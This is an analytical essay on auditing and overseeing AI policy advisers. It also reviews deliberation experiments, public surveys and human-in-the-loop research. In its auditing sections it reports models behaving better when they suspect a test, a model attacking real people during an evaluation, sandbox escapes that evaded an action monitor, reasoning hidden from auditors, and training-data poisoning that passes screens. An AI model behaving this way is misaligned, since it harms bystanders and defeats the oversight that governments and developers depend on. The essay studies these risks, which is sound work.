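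Auditors can detect a slant much more easily if they guess whom it would benefit. If 1 in 5 recommendations about regulating AI companies is slanted, and the reviewer recognises every slant, checking 14 of them at random gives about a 96% chance of finding at least one. Auditors could also ask for each recommendation twice, once about the model's developer and once about an invented company with the same products. A consistent difference over many pairs would be evidence of a slant even if nobody knew the right way to regulate either company. Both methods work only for beneficiaries that auditors think to test.

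Human advisers can have hidden aims too, and these are no easier to find in a single memo. A ministry that makes 20 major decisions a year would take 15 years to collect 299 recommendations from its chief adviser. An auditor can collect that many from an AI adviser in an afternoon by inventing cases. However, a slant in the model might affect every department that uses it.

### When the model suspects a test

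Invented cases are useful only if the model treats them as it would treat real ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered the possibility that its alignment was being evaluated.

Suppose an auditor runs 500 cases, the model suspects a test in 480 of them, and it behaves well in all 500. If suspicion makes no difference to its behaviour, the auditor can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than 0.6% of the time. But if it might behave better when it suspects a test, only the other 20 cases directly show how it behaves when it does not. At the same confidence level, 20 good results are consistent with misbehaviour up to about 14% of the time.

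Good test results are hard to interpret when a model can tell it is being tested, because it might behave differently otherwise, though a well-aligned model could notice the test and give the same advice anyway. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested.

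A model can also mistake reality for a test, and an adviser that treats a real border crisis as an exercise could give reckless advice. During one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A ministry therefore learns little by asking an adviser whether it would ever put lives at risk. The paper recommends counting bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions that the situation may be simulated.

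Auditors often read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, but this reasoning is becoming less informative. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing their working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for the previous best model, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use. Still, auditors have less reason than before to expect a model's written reasoning to mention a hidden aim or a suspicion that it is being tested.

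Policy advice is easier to test realistically than hacking. Researchers have to build a convincing fake network to test whether a model would break into a computer network, but they can test its advice on class sizes by sending it a question that a real official asked last week, in the official's own words. This advantage is smallest for the most important decisions, because a question about whether to launch a nuclear weapon is nearly always a test.

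### Training data that pass inspection

Training data that appear harmless can still cause broad misalignment, according to *Alignment Forecasting* (2026). For example, a saboteur could have an AI system write innocent-looking texts meant to corrupt an adviser, test them against a safety screen, and keep the ones that pass. So if good behaviour in tests proves little, a government that instead asks the developer to show that the training data were clean may not get reliable evidence either.

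Sabotaging the training data would be harder if the saboteur had no access to the tool the developer uses to screen it, or if the developer limited the number of attempts. Even so, a certificate of clean data might not make up for doubtful test results, because an inspector who looked only for political propaganda could easily approve a collection of short stories used for the sabotage.

Another approach is to examine training data and forecast misalignment before training begins. *Alignment Forecasting* introduces a method for this that does significantly better than chance. Editing real training data in response to the method's warnings often improved models' scores on multiple-choice questions about alignment, but it was unclear whether their behaviour improved. The paper also warns against retraining a model each time it fails a test, because the model may learn to pass the tests or to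 hide its misalignment. A ministry should therefore keep some test questions that the developer never sees.

### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes its own assessments of the danger from its models. In August 2026 it raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour generally. It gives four supporting arguments, each of which alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they do not all depend on the same evidence. If models had recognised the tests, both the assessment of the current models and the reassuring experience with earlier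 ones could be weaker. Among the report's limitations, Anthropic lists the possibility that such awareness is more common than it believes.

In October, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR had also agreed with Anthropic a year earlier, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), partly because of limited capabilities.

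This is less reassuring about an adviser than about a catastrophe, because a model that cannot carry out a long secret operation may still be able to slant a memo about schools, which takes no more skill than writing an honest one. As models improve, METR's reason for calm will weaken and governments will have more reason to consult them. Other audits have a similar focus. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start operating without permission. It left out indirect ways of undermining human control, according to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026). Slanted advice would probably be one of those ways.

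Outsiders also depend on the developer for their evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it removed nothing. METR's evaluators had much more access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerned the pace of research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions, but readers had to take them largely on trust. A government buying an AI adviser could require in the contract that its own auditors be allowed to see such evidence in confidence.

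### What developers want models to do on contested questions

An audit can use a developer's published rules as the standard for judging a model. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* reported that, in its 2025 Spec, OpenAI asked models to represent significant viewpoints fairly "without imposing an editorial stance". The version of 29 October 2026 is built around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, on contested questions, a model may take a side when asked but should otherwise be objective, and that it should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

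OpenAI wants its models to be objective by default and to abandon objectivity only on explicit instruction, so that the change is visible. A minister who asks for the best case for closing schools should therefore get a one-sided answer, while one who asks what to do about schools should get the arguments on both sides. An auditor can tell whether one-sided advice was requested only if they can read all the instructions the model received, including a contractor's.

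OpenAI's new Model Spec relies more on judgement. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations that their instructions do not address. That is sensible, since no rulebook could cover every policy question, but it makes auditing harder. A reviewer can check whether an answer gave both sides more easily than whether the model understood what a minister was trying to achieve.

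OpenAI has tried to limit this freedom. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides what someone "really" wants, or "what future society should choose". It should instead point out consequences that people may have overlooked, help them think, and leave the decision to them. This would rule out an adviser that acted on its own prediction of what voters would want after long reflection, as in Yudkowsky's proposal. Under the spec, models should also support people's attempts to oversee, correct or shut them down. Mowshowitz approves of much of this but complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they do not teach a model what to do in hard cases. Mowshowitz also contrasts OpenAI's rules with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasizes character and virtue more. Character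 may be a better guide in situations that nobody foresaw, but an auditor can more easily show that a model broke a rule than that it lacked good character.

Neither approach guarantees the behaviour it describes. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. When it tested them on about 500 political prompts, they stayed close to objective on neutral questions and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones (*Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*). Published rules do let outsiders tell whether a model failed to follow its developer's policy or followed a policy they dislike. The developer should fix an adviser that slants its answers against the rules, but a government that rejects the rules themselves needs different rules or a different adviser.

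### An adviser without power to act

A government can remove many dangers by using an AI system for advice and giving it no power to act. The attack on real people during AISI's test was possible because the model had tools and could reach the internet. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest of AISI's simulated sandboxes, which are meant to confine a model, 45% of the escapes Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without alerting a monitor that checked only its actions. For earlier models the figure was below 15%. The version tested had its safeguards switched off, and it refused to try in 64% of runs. A system that can only answer questions has far fewer opportunities to escape or attack people. Officials can also take their time over its advice, show it to a critic, or ignore it.

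Requiring officials to approve an AI adviser's recommendations offers protection only if they sometimes reject them. Suppose an adviser makes 1,000 recommendations, 10 of them slanted, and officials approve 98% of the total without noticing which ones are slanted. On average, 9.8 of the slanted recommendations take effect, compared with 10 if the system could act alone. An adviser whose advice is always followed holds power, whatever its formal role. A high approval rate does not by itself show that review is failing, since officials should approve nearly everything from a very good adviser. Review helps when officials reject bad recommendations more often than good ones, which depends on how accurately people review a machine's work.

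An adviser can also influence decisions that officials make themselves. If it mentions only opening or closing schools, ministers may debate those two options for a week without considering half attendance. A second system from a different developer might suggest options the first left out, though systems trained on similar texts can share the same gaps. A government could also record each time officials depart from the advice and later compare the results. If they almost never depart from it, the government should audit the adviser as strictly as a system that acts on its own.

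## Experiments and surveys on what people will accept from AI

An audit can show that an AI adviser is honest about how many infections a school closure would prevent, but not how many prevented infections would justify a month of lost lessons. Some researchers have put questions of this kind to the people affected, in experiments where an AI system proposes a rule or writes a statement and a group of people judges it.

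### A rule designed to win votes

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, trained an AI system to divide money in whatever way the players of a game would vote for. Each game has four players and ten rounds. In every round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive the same amount, from 2 to 10 depending on the game. The players choose how many of their coins to put into a common fund, which grows by 60%, and a rule then divides the fund among them.

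Suppose the rich player puts in 5 of 10 coins, and three poor players put in both of their 2 coins. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and three familiar rules would divide it as follows:

| Rule | Rich player gets | Each poor player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to the coins a player put in (libertarian) | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of their own coins a player put in (liberal egalitarian) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

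When the fund was split equally, contributions fell over time because players who put in nothing got as much back as everyone else. The libertarian rule ends this free riding but leaves the poor players with far less than the rich player. The liberal egalitarian rule rewards poor players who give all they have. But the rich player in this example puts in 5 coins and gets back 2.5. Rich players in the experiment did not learn to contribute more, which left less to share.

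To find a more popular rule, Koster and colleagues first recorded people playing the game and trained neural networks to imitate how they contributed and voted. The AI system then adjusted its rule by trial and error to win these simulated players' votes. The researchers tested the resulting rule on new people, added the new data and repeated the process. Because the simulated players changed their contributions when the rule changed, the method accounted for the kind of response that Lucas warned about, at least within the game.

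In the main test, players tried the AI system's rule and a rival for ten rounds each, then voted on which to use in a final round for more money. The AI system's rule won 66.2% of the votes against equal shares, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian one. It resembled the liberal egalitarian rule, except that it paid almost nothing to anyone who put in less than about half of their coins. The researchers also trained 61 former players for about an hour to divide the fund and paid them £2 per vote, but 63.3% of players preferred the AI system's rule to theirs.

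These voters were better informed than most, since they had just played under both rules. But players could vote for whichever rule paid them more, so a majority could choose a rule that left the group worse off. For example, a rule that gives three poor players one extra coin each and costs the rich player six can win by three votes to one, even though the group loses three coins overall. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a majority over a minority, and say their results do not support "AI government". The AI system's rule also did not always win. When the poor players had only 2 coins each, it got 47.4% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, though the difference from half could be due to chance.

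The majority in this game had to treat the rich player reasonably well because it needed that player's coins. When Koster and colleagues trained another version of the system on simulated players who cared only about their own winnings, it learned to pay out mainly to the poor. Real rich players soon stopped contributing, everyone was worse off, and 57.2% of players overall preferred the original rule. The families whose homes a dam would flood lack this protection because they have nothing comparable to withhold.

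### Statements that a group will endorse

Few political questions can be reduced to dividing coins, and people usually argue about them in words. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) introduced a system for such arguments called the Habermas Machine. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who argued that rational people would reach agreement if they could discuss matters under ideal conditions.

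Groups of about five people in Britain considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each person privately wrote a short opinion. A language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to simulate an election among the drafts. Tessler and colleagues chose a voting method in which near-identical drafts do not split the vote, though no such election can meet all of Arrow's conditions. The members then ranked the leading drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner, and the system used the criticisms to write new drafts. Finally, the members ranked the new drafts and chose between the original winner and the revised one, preferring the revised one about two-thirds of the time.

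For comparison, one member of each of 75 groups acted as a human mediator, writing statements and competing for a bonus if they won. Participants preferred the AI system's statement 56% of the time. The system's statements were usually longer, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found them clearer and less influenced by the writer's opinion, but no better at including the minority's view. The human mediators were amateurs with some training, so the result does not show that the system would outperform a professional mediator.

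The discussions also brought people's views closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group that splits four to one scores 60. The average rose by about 8 points, roughly as much as if one person had changed sides in every fifth group. Agreement did not rise when people only read and rated each other's opinions, but it seemed to rise when a human mediator wrote the winning statement, so the benefit may come from mediation in general. The AI system's main advantage is that it writes a statement in seconds.

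Minorities made up 29% of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statement and 36% in the revised one. Still, the side that began as the majority gained supporters more often, in 29% to 32% of discussions, compared with 20% to 26% for the minority.

Tessler and colleagues then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the British population. Over three weekly sessions, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier to get rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements caused these changes. However, the assembly heard no experts, and the Habermas Machine does not check facts. If everyone in a group had believed in March 2020 that children could not spread COVID-19, the group could have agreed on a statement that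 said so.

### What agreement can hide

People who disagree about school closures could all endorse the statement that schools should stay open for as long as it is safe. They would still disagree about how much risk is safe, which is the conflict the government needs to resolve. An experiment from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago suggests that this is a real problem. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), AI agents negotiated policies on behalf of simulated citizens. When the agents drafted written policies, they agreed so readily that all 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible point. The researchers therefore made them divide a fixed budget among four priorities, and the outcomes then varied more and left more room for dissatisfaction. Simulated citizens may be easier to please than real ones, but a ministry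 that wants to know what people value would probably learn more by asking them to divide a budget than by asking them to approve a written policy.

Some critics object to the goal of agreement itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) relays the scholar Volpe's argument that Habermas never said discussion should aim at consensus, and that a system built to produce it may undermine people's freedom to work out their own views. Tessler and colleagues reply that people may endorse a statement because it fairly describes their disagreement. That is a good defence of statements that do describe it fairly, but the system selects statements by predicted approval, so it favours an accurate account of a disagreement only if the members like it. Polis, another tool for public discussion, avoids this problem by having people vote on one another's short statements and showing which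 groups disagree about what, as *Habermolt* (2026) explains.

People in the minority might accept losing more readily if they understood why others disagreed. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a system that interviews people about their experience of an issue and displays their accounts next to predicted support for each policy. In a randomised experiment, all 181 participants saw decisions that went against their wishes, and those who explored the display considered the process more legitimate. Such a display could help a country live with its disagreements, but it could also help a government win acceptance for a bad decision, since the experiment measured how people felt about the decisions and not whether the decisions were good.

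*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) summarises a study in which telling people about AI's role in a discussion made them less willing to join, especially if they already distrusted AI. A public consultation that uses AI could therefore find broad agreement partly because sceptics stayed away.

### Sending an AI system to speak for you

The Habermas Machine still requires people to read, write and return for each round, which few would do for every law. Anthis and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could take a person's place by comparing three ways for 746 people to help divide a budget for AI safety. People discussed the budget themselves with four AI agents playing other citizens, sent an agent that had interviewed them in their place, or gave their views to a single AI system that wrote the budget alone.

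Most people preferred to take part themselves, and they preferred sending an agent to relying on the single system. Sending an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between relying on the single system and taking part themselves. For example, if people rated the single system 50 out of 100 and their own participation 60, they would rate the agents about 57. Because the other speakers were always AI agents, the experiment does not show how people would feel about sending an agent to a meeting with their neighbours.

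Representation by AI agents can also be unequal. In nearly 6,000 further discussions with simulated citizens, agents had more influence on the budget if they were instructed to write at length, cooperate less or state exact figures, and also if they spoke later. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those on four other models, and agents running on Mistral Large had less. A citizen whose agent ran on a better model and cooperated less could therefore gain more influence than neighbours who also had agents.

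Some real uses of AI in public discussion don't give it the power to choose a policy. Anthis and colleagues mention that the city government of Washington, D.C. deployed a discussion platform called Deliberation.io in 2025. *Enhancing structured democratic dialogues* (Laouris, Kovacevic and Hallside, 2026) examines a structured dialogue in which an AI assistant reworded participants' ideas. Most participants approved of the rewording, while a third remained sceptical.

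### Wanting advice without wanting to be governed

Surveys suggest that people would rather have AI explain issues to them than decide for them. The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that gathers public views on AI, surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries about AI and democracy in the ninth round of its Global Dialogues. When asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, 49.7% chose to decide for themselves with an AI system explaining the issues, and only 3.7% wanted an AI system to decide on their behalf.

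Yet 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their elected representatives do, about ten times the 3.7% who wanted AI to decide. This gap fits Estlund's point that being right does not make anyone the boss. But only 8.4% wanted a human to decide for them, so the low support for AI does not show that people prefer politicians. Most apparently wanted to make the decision themselves, and although people can do that for a local matter such as a village hall, they can hardly do it for every clause of a tax code.

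Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), in *Democracy by algorithm?*, surveyed 990 people in Britain and 2,117 in Japan on whether AI should help members of parliament make better decisions, and whether AI or robots should make decisions instead of them. In both countries, support was higher for helping politicians than for replacing them, and British respondents were especially opposed to replacement. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reports a similar result from a German experiment on public administration, in which participants in 2020 saw AI as more legitimate when it supported human decision-makers than when it replaced them.

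AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, reported in *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI* (2025) that 77% of more than 1,000 people said they were unlikely to ask an AI system about parties, candidates or election issues.

People may also vote differently from how they answer surveys. In an earlier European poll, 25% favoured letting AI make important decisions about running their country, but *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) notes that AI candidates have done badly in real elections. One called AI Mayor received 516 votes in 2022. Voters may have rejected an obscure candidate as much as the idea of government by AI, so these results are weak evidence too.

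### The stakes and the final say

In the ninth Global Dialogue, people were less willing to involve AI when the stakes were higher. For everyday administrative decisions, 45.4% preferred help from AI and 27.2% preferred help from a person. But 70.6% said that AI should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8% said that it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. They gave these answers after being told to assume that AI would decide more accurately than people, so better forecasts alone would probably not change them. One widely endorsed reason was that humans, unlike AI, have to live with the decision.

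Human involvement seems to matter less in routine cases. In a British experiment with 2,143 people, researchers described systems for processing visas and parking permits that differed in cost, accuracy and human involvement. Human involvement made the systems more acceptable, but cost and accuracy mattered more, according to the University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness*. However, a visa decision is not routine for the applicant, and most British respondents will never need a visa from their own government.

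People also doubt that governments would keep a human in charge. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, asked people in 2025 how confident they were that government agencies would achieve six things when using AI. Its *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports that 43% expected better services and 42% lower costs, but only 35% expected fair treatment. On whether people would keep the final say in critical areas, 37% were confident and 36% were not. The most common result, for 35% of respondents, was confidence in none of the six. (Whether a human's final say really makes decisions safer is a separate matter.)

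In *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), 1,198 people in Britain considered the use of AI in decisions about tax, welfare and bail. Hearing about gains in efficiency raised their trust in government but made them feel less in control. Trust and the sense of control both fell when the descriptions also covered risks, such as the government becoming dependent on the system. Overall, 49% wanted the government to use less AI and 19% wanted it to use more. A minister who promotes an AI adviser's speed might therefore gain some trust, then lose it when critics describe the drawbacks.

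### Why trust does not show that AI is trustworthy

The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, which summarises seven rounds of dialogues with more than 6,000 people, reports that 58% trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, while 37% thought AI could make better decisions than those representatives. The project's *Democracy and AI* gives 58% for a statement about better decisions, probably because somebody mixed up the two questions. The difference between the questions matters because a person can trust a chatbot to be helpful without thinking it should set taxes.

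National polls with more representative samples give much lower figures. In an Ipsos survey published on 17 September 2026, 15% of people in France trusted AI assistants, compared with 8% for politicians and 10% for government ministers (Chauvin 2026, *Un sondage l'affirme*). AI scored higher mainly because the French think so little of their politicians. Doctors scored 70% and scientists 63%, so the people who usually advise ministers on a pandemic would start with far more public trust than an AI adviser. In the Global Dialogues, 55% of participants trusted chatbots. Part of the gap with France is probably because the dialogues recruit people online and 67% of the ninth round's participants were under 35. The countries and the wording also differ.

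Even a perfectly representative poll would provide little evidence about whether AI deserves trust. People form their opinion of a chatbot mostly from everyday use. They can tell whether a recipe worked, but not whether following advice on school closures will lower pupils' incomes in twenty years. If a developer slanted one policy recommendation in a hundred, almost no user would notice, and the poll results would stay the same.

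Some qualities that win trust may make advice worse. In the 2025 dialogues, 44.5% of people felt more certain of their beliefs after using AI, and only 4.8% felt less certain. Chatbots could have given them good evidence, but sycophancy would produce the same result. An adviser that agreed with everyone could be popular with all sides of a dispute, even when most of them must be wrong.

People also trust chatbots more than the companies that build them. In the dialogues, 55% trusted the chatbots and about 34% trusted the companies. Johnson (2026) writes in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* that most American voters do not trust AI company leaders to make decisions in society's interest. Those companies train the chatbots, so anyone who distrusts the companies has a reason to distrust at least some of the chatbots' advice.

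Distrust is equally poor evidence that the advice is bad. The OECD found that people who trust their government tend to be more optimistic about its use of AI, so low trust in an AI adviser may reflect an unpopular government more than a bad adviser. Public trust still affects what a government can achieve with good advice. Half attendance at schools, for example, reduces infections only if parents are willing to keep their children home on the right days.

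## Whether keeping a human in the loop makes decisions safer

In March 2020, the modellers advised and ministers decided. Many people would want to keep that division with an AI adviser by requiring a person to approve what it recommends, an arrangement known as a human in the loop. There are four separate reasons for wanting one:

- Catching errors: an official may notice that the adviser has misread a report or left out an option.
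- Supplying values: somebody has to decide how much lost schooling a given reduction in infections is worth.
- Bearing responsibility: voters can remove a minister and an inquiry can question one, but neither can punish a model.
- Keeping the power to reverse course: a government that still makes its own decisions can stop following an adviser that turns out to be bad.

Evidence against one reason for keeping a human in the loop need not weaken the others. If officials are bad at spotting mistakes, a ministry has less reason to have them check forecasts, but it still needs someone to choose the discount rate. And even if elected politicians should make the decision, they may not notice when the advice is wrong.

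### What a veto is worth

Suppose an AI adviser answers 100 yes-or-no questions for a ministry and gets 90 right. An official reviews the answers and corrects 5 of the 10 errors, but also overturns 8 correct answers. The ministry ends up with 90 + 5 − 8 = 87 correct answers, 3 fewer than it would have had without the review.

The official may still be worth having, because some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose that all 100 answers are recommendations to adopt a proposal, and that adopting a bad one does 20 units of harm and refusing a good one does 1. The vetoes then prevent 100 units of harm and cause 8, so the total falls from 200 units to 108. At these rates, review reduces total harm whenever adopting a bad proposal does more than 1.6 times as much harm as refusing a good one.

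But a mistaken refusal can do more harm than a mistaken approval, for example when an adviser recommends an urgent measure against an epidemic. If the harms assigned to the two mistakes are swapped, the same vetoes prevent 5 units of harm and cause 160.

The value of a veto also depends on how good the adviser is. The table is for a hypothetical official who always stops half of the adviser's errors and overturns the same share of its right answers as before.

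| Right answers before review | Errors stopped | Right answers overturned | Right answers after review | Cost ratio above which review pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 15 | 6.2 | 78.8 | 0.4 |
| 90 | 5 | 8 | 87 | 1.6 |
| 99 | 0.5 | 8.8 | 90.7 | 17.6 |

Replacing the adviser that is right 90% of the time with one that is right 99% of the time improves the ministry's decisions by less than 4 percentage points, because the official loses most of the gain by overruling correct advice. A sensible official would overrule a better adviser less often, but would first have to find out that it is better.

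### How well people and AI decide together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments that measured how people, AI systems and the two together performed on the same task. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

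The average combines two opposite patterns. People and an AI system together did better than either alone when the people were better at the task (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI system alone when the AI system was better (g = −0.54). One study in the collection found both patterns with AI systems that were right 73% of the time. People classifying images of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with an AI system's help. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with help, which was still less accurate than the AI system alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI system.

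These results are evidence against human review only when its purpose is to make an accurate system more accurate. People with AI did much better than people without it (g = 0.64), so a government that keeps ministers in charge for other reasons can still expect to benefit from consulting a good system.

*Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article in the psychology magazine *In-Mind*, gives three reasons why people overrule systems that are better than they are: they underestimate accurate systems, trust human judgement more, and feel a need to contribute when they are responsible for the result. If so, two of the reasons for human approval can conflict, because making officials answerable for a decision may also tempt them to change good advice. The fear of blame that Shulman counts on can also lead officials to approve advice they should have stopped.

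The experiments may also underestimate what people can learn to do. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 74 papers that reported these experiments and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. The typical study was one session of about 30 cases with no practice, so participants had little chance to discover when the AI system was reliable.

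When people received feedback, the human-AI combination did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), and without feedback it did slightly worse (g = −0.17), though either difference could be due to chance. The contrast was larger when the AI system explained its answers, with a gain of 0.30 if people also received feedback and a loss of 0.31 if they did not. The gain could be due to chance, but the loss probably was not. An official who reads persuasive explanations and never learns how the advice turned out may therefore do worse than one who gets no explanations.

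This is promising, but no study in the collection randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. The pattern still held when Berger and colleagues adjusted for the differences that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded.

### Whether officials follow bad advice

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) looked for automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine despite having reason to doubt it. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. When other information contradicted the advice, participants in all three experiments followed an algorithm no more readily than a human expert. This is reassuring about algorithms compared with human experts, but officials could still defer too much to both.

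In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. Civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because a recent scandal over childcare benefits had made them alert to discrimination. If reviewers share an adviser's prejudices, they will approve errors that repeatedly harm the same people and stop only those that surprise them.

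*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a 2025 experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then saw a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, who had done the same task in 2022.

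On the easier images, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI system's advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, compared with 9.0% for the public. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8% of the time and the public about 18%. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, which is how a ministry would want its officials to behave.

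Kahn and colleagues credit the cadets' training, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task. They got 77% of their practice answers right, while the public got 52%, hardly better than chance. The gap in following bad advice remained after the researchers adjusted for this difference in skill, but the two surveys were also three years apart, and the public gained experience with AI in that time.

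Both groups apparently rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is not clear evidence of serious distrust of AI. It may count people who kept a first answer that already agreed with the AI system, and so did not reject its advice. The number of trials is about what one would expect if the analysis included them.

Distrusting an automated system can be deadly. Kahn and colleagues mention the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian.

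### How far such tasks resemble policy

A minister deciding about schools should be able to review an AI's advice better than the cadets who identified aircraft in the experiments. The cadets had seconds, worked alone and gave answers that were either right or wrong. A minister may have days and a staff, can ask the AI follow-up questions, and can send its answer to a critic. But the minister may find errors harder to spot, because a wrong forecast of pupils' future earnings may look as plausible as a correct one, whereas the cadets could check the shape of the wings against a guide.

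Feedback is also scarce in government. Berger and colleagues note that people learn little when feedback is late or unreliable, and a minister who closes schools will be out of office long before anyone knows how the closures affected pupils' earnings. Officials could practise on cases with known answers. A ministry could show them AI forecasts of the results of completed trials, such as the trials Vivalt collected, ask which forecasts they would change, and then show them the actual results.

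Vaccaro and colleagues included only experiments published by June 2023, so most of the AI systems tested were far weaker than today's. If the pattern they found holds, human corrections will do harm more often as AI systems get stronger. Few officials forecast as well as the best AI systems now do, so a minister who adjusts a good system's forecast by instinct will probably make it worse.

A policy recommendation also contains judgements about what matters, which the experiments did not involve. A natural response is to divide the work, so that a minister accepts the adviser's forecast of infections unless there is a specific reason to doubt it, but personally decides how to weigh infections against lessons. Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend giving the human and the AI the parts each does best. Only three of the experiments tried this, and their small average gain (g = 0.22) could easily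 be due to chance.

People and AI together did better when creating something, such as a text or an image, than when choosing from a fixed list. The difference was statistically significant, although the gain on creative tasks was not. This is weak evidence that officials may contribute more by helping to write the options than by approving one at the end.

### When approval protects the system

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and found that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee the algorithms. Green argues that the evidence suggests they cannot, and that the policies therefore cause harm. They make it acceptable for a government to use a flawed or controversial system, because a person will supposedly catch its mistakes. When the system does go wrong, the agency and the vendor can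 blame the official who approved the result.

*EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, quotes a similar complaint that too many people see oversight as a "panacea".

Green's criticism applies to responsibility as well as to catching errors. An official who had eight minutes, no access to the data and no authority to refuse has not really made the decision. Holding that official responsible punishes the wrong person and leaves those who chose the system with little reason to fix it. Failures such as Robodebt, Australia's automated scheme for recovering welfare debts, are evidence about how often governments use systems they should have rejected at the start.

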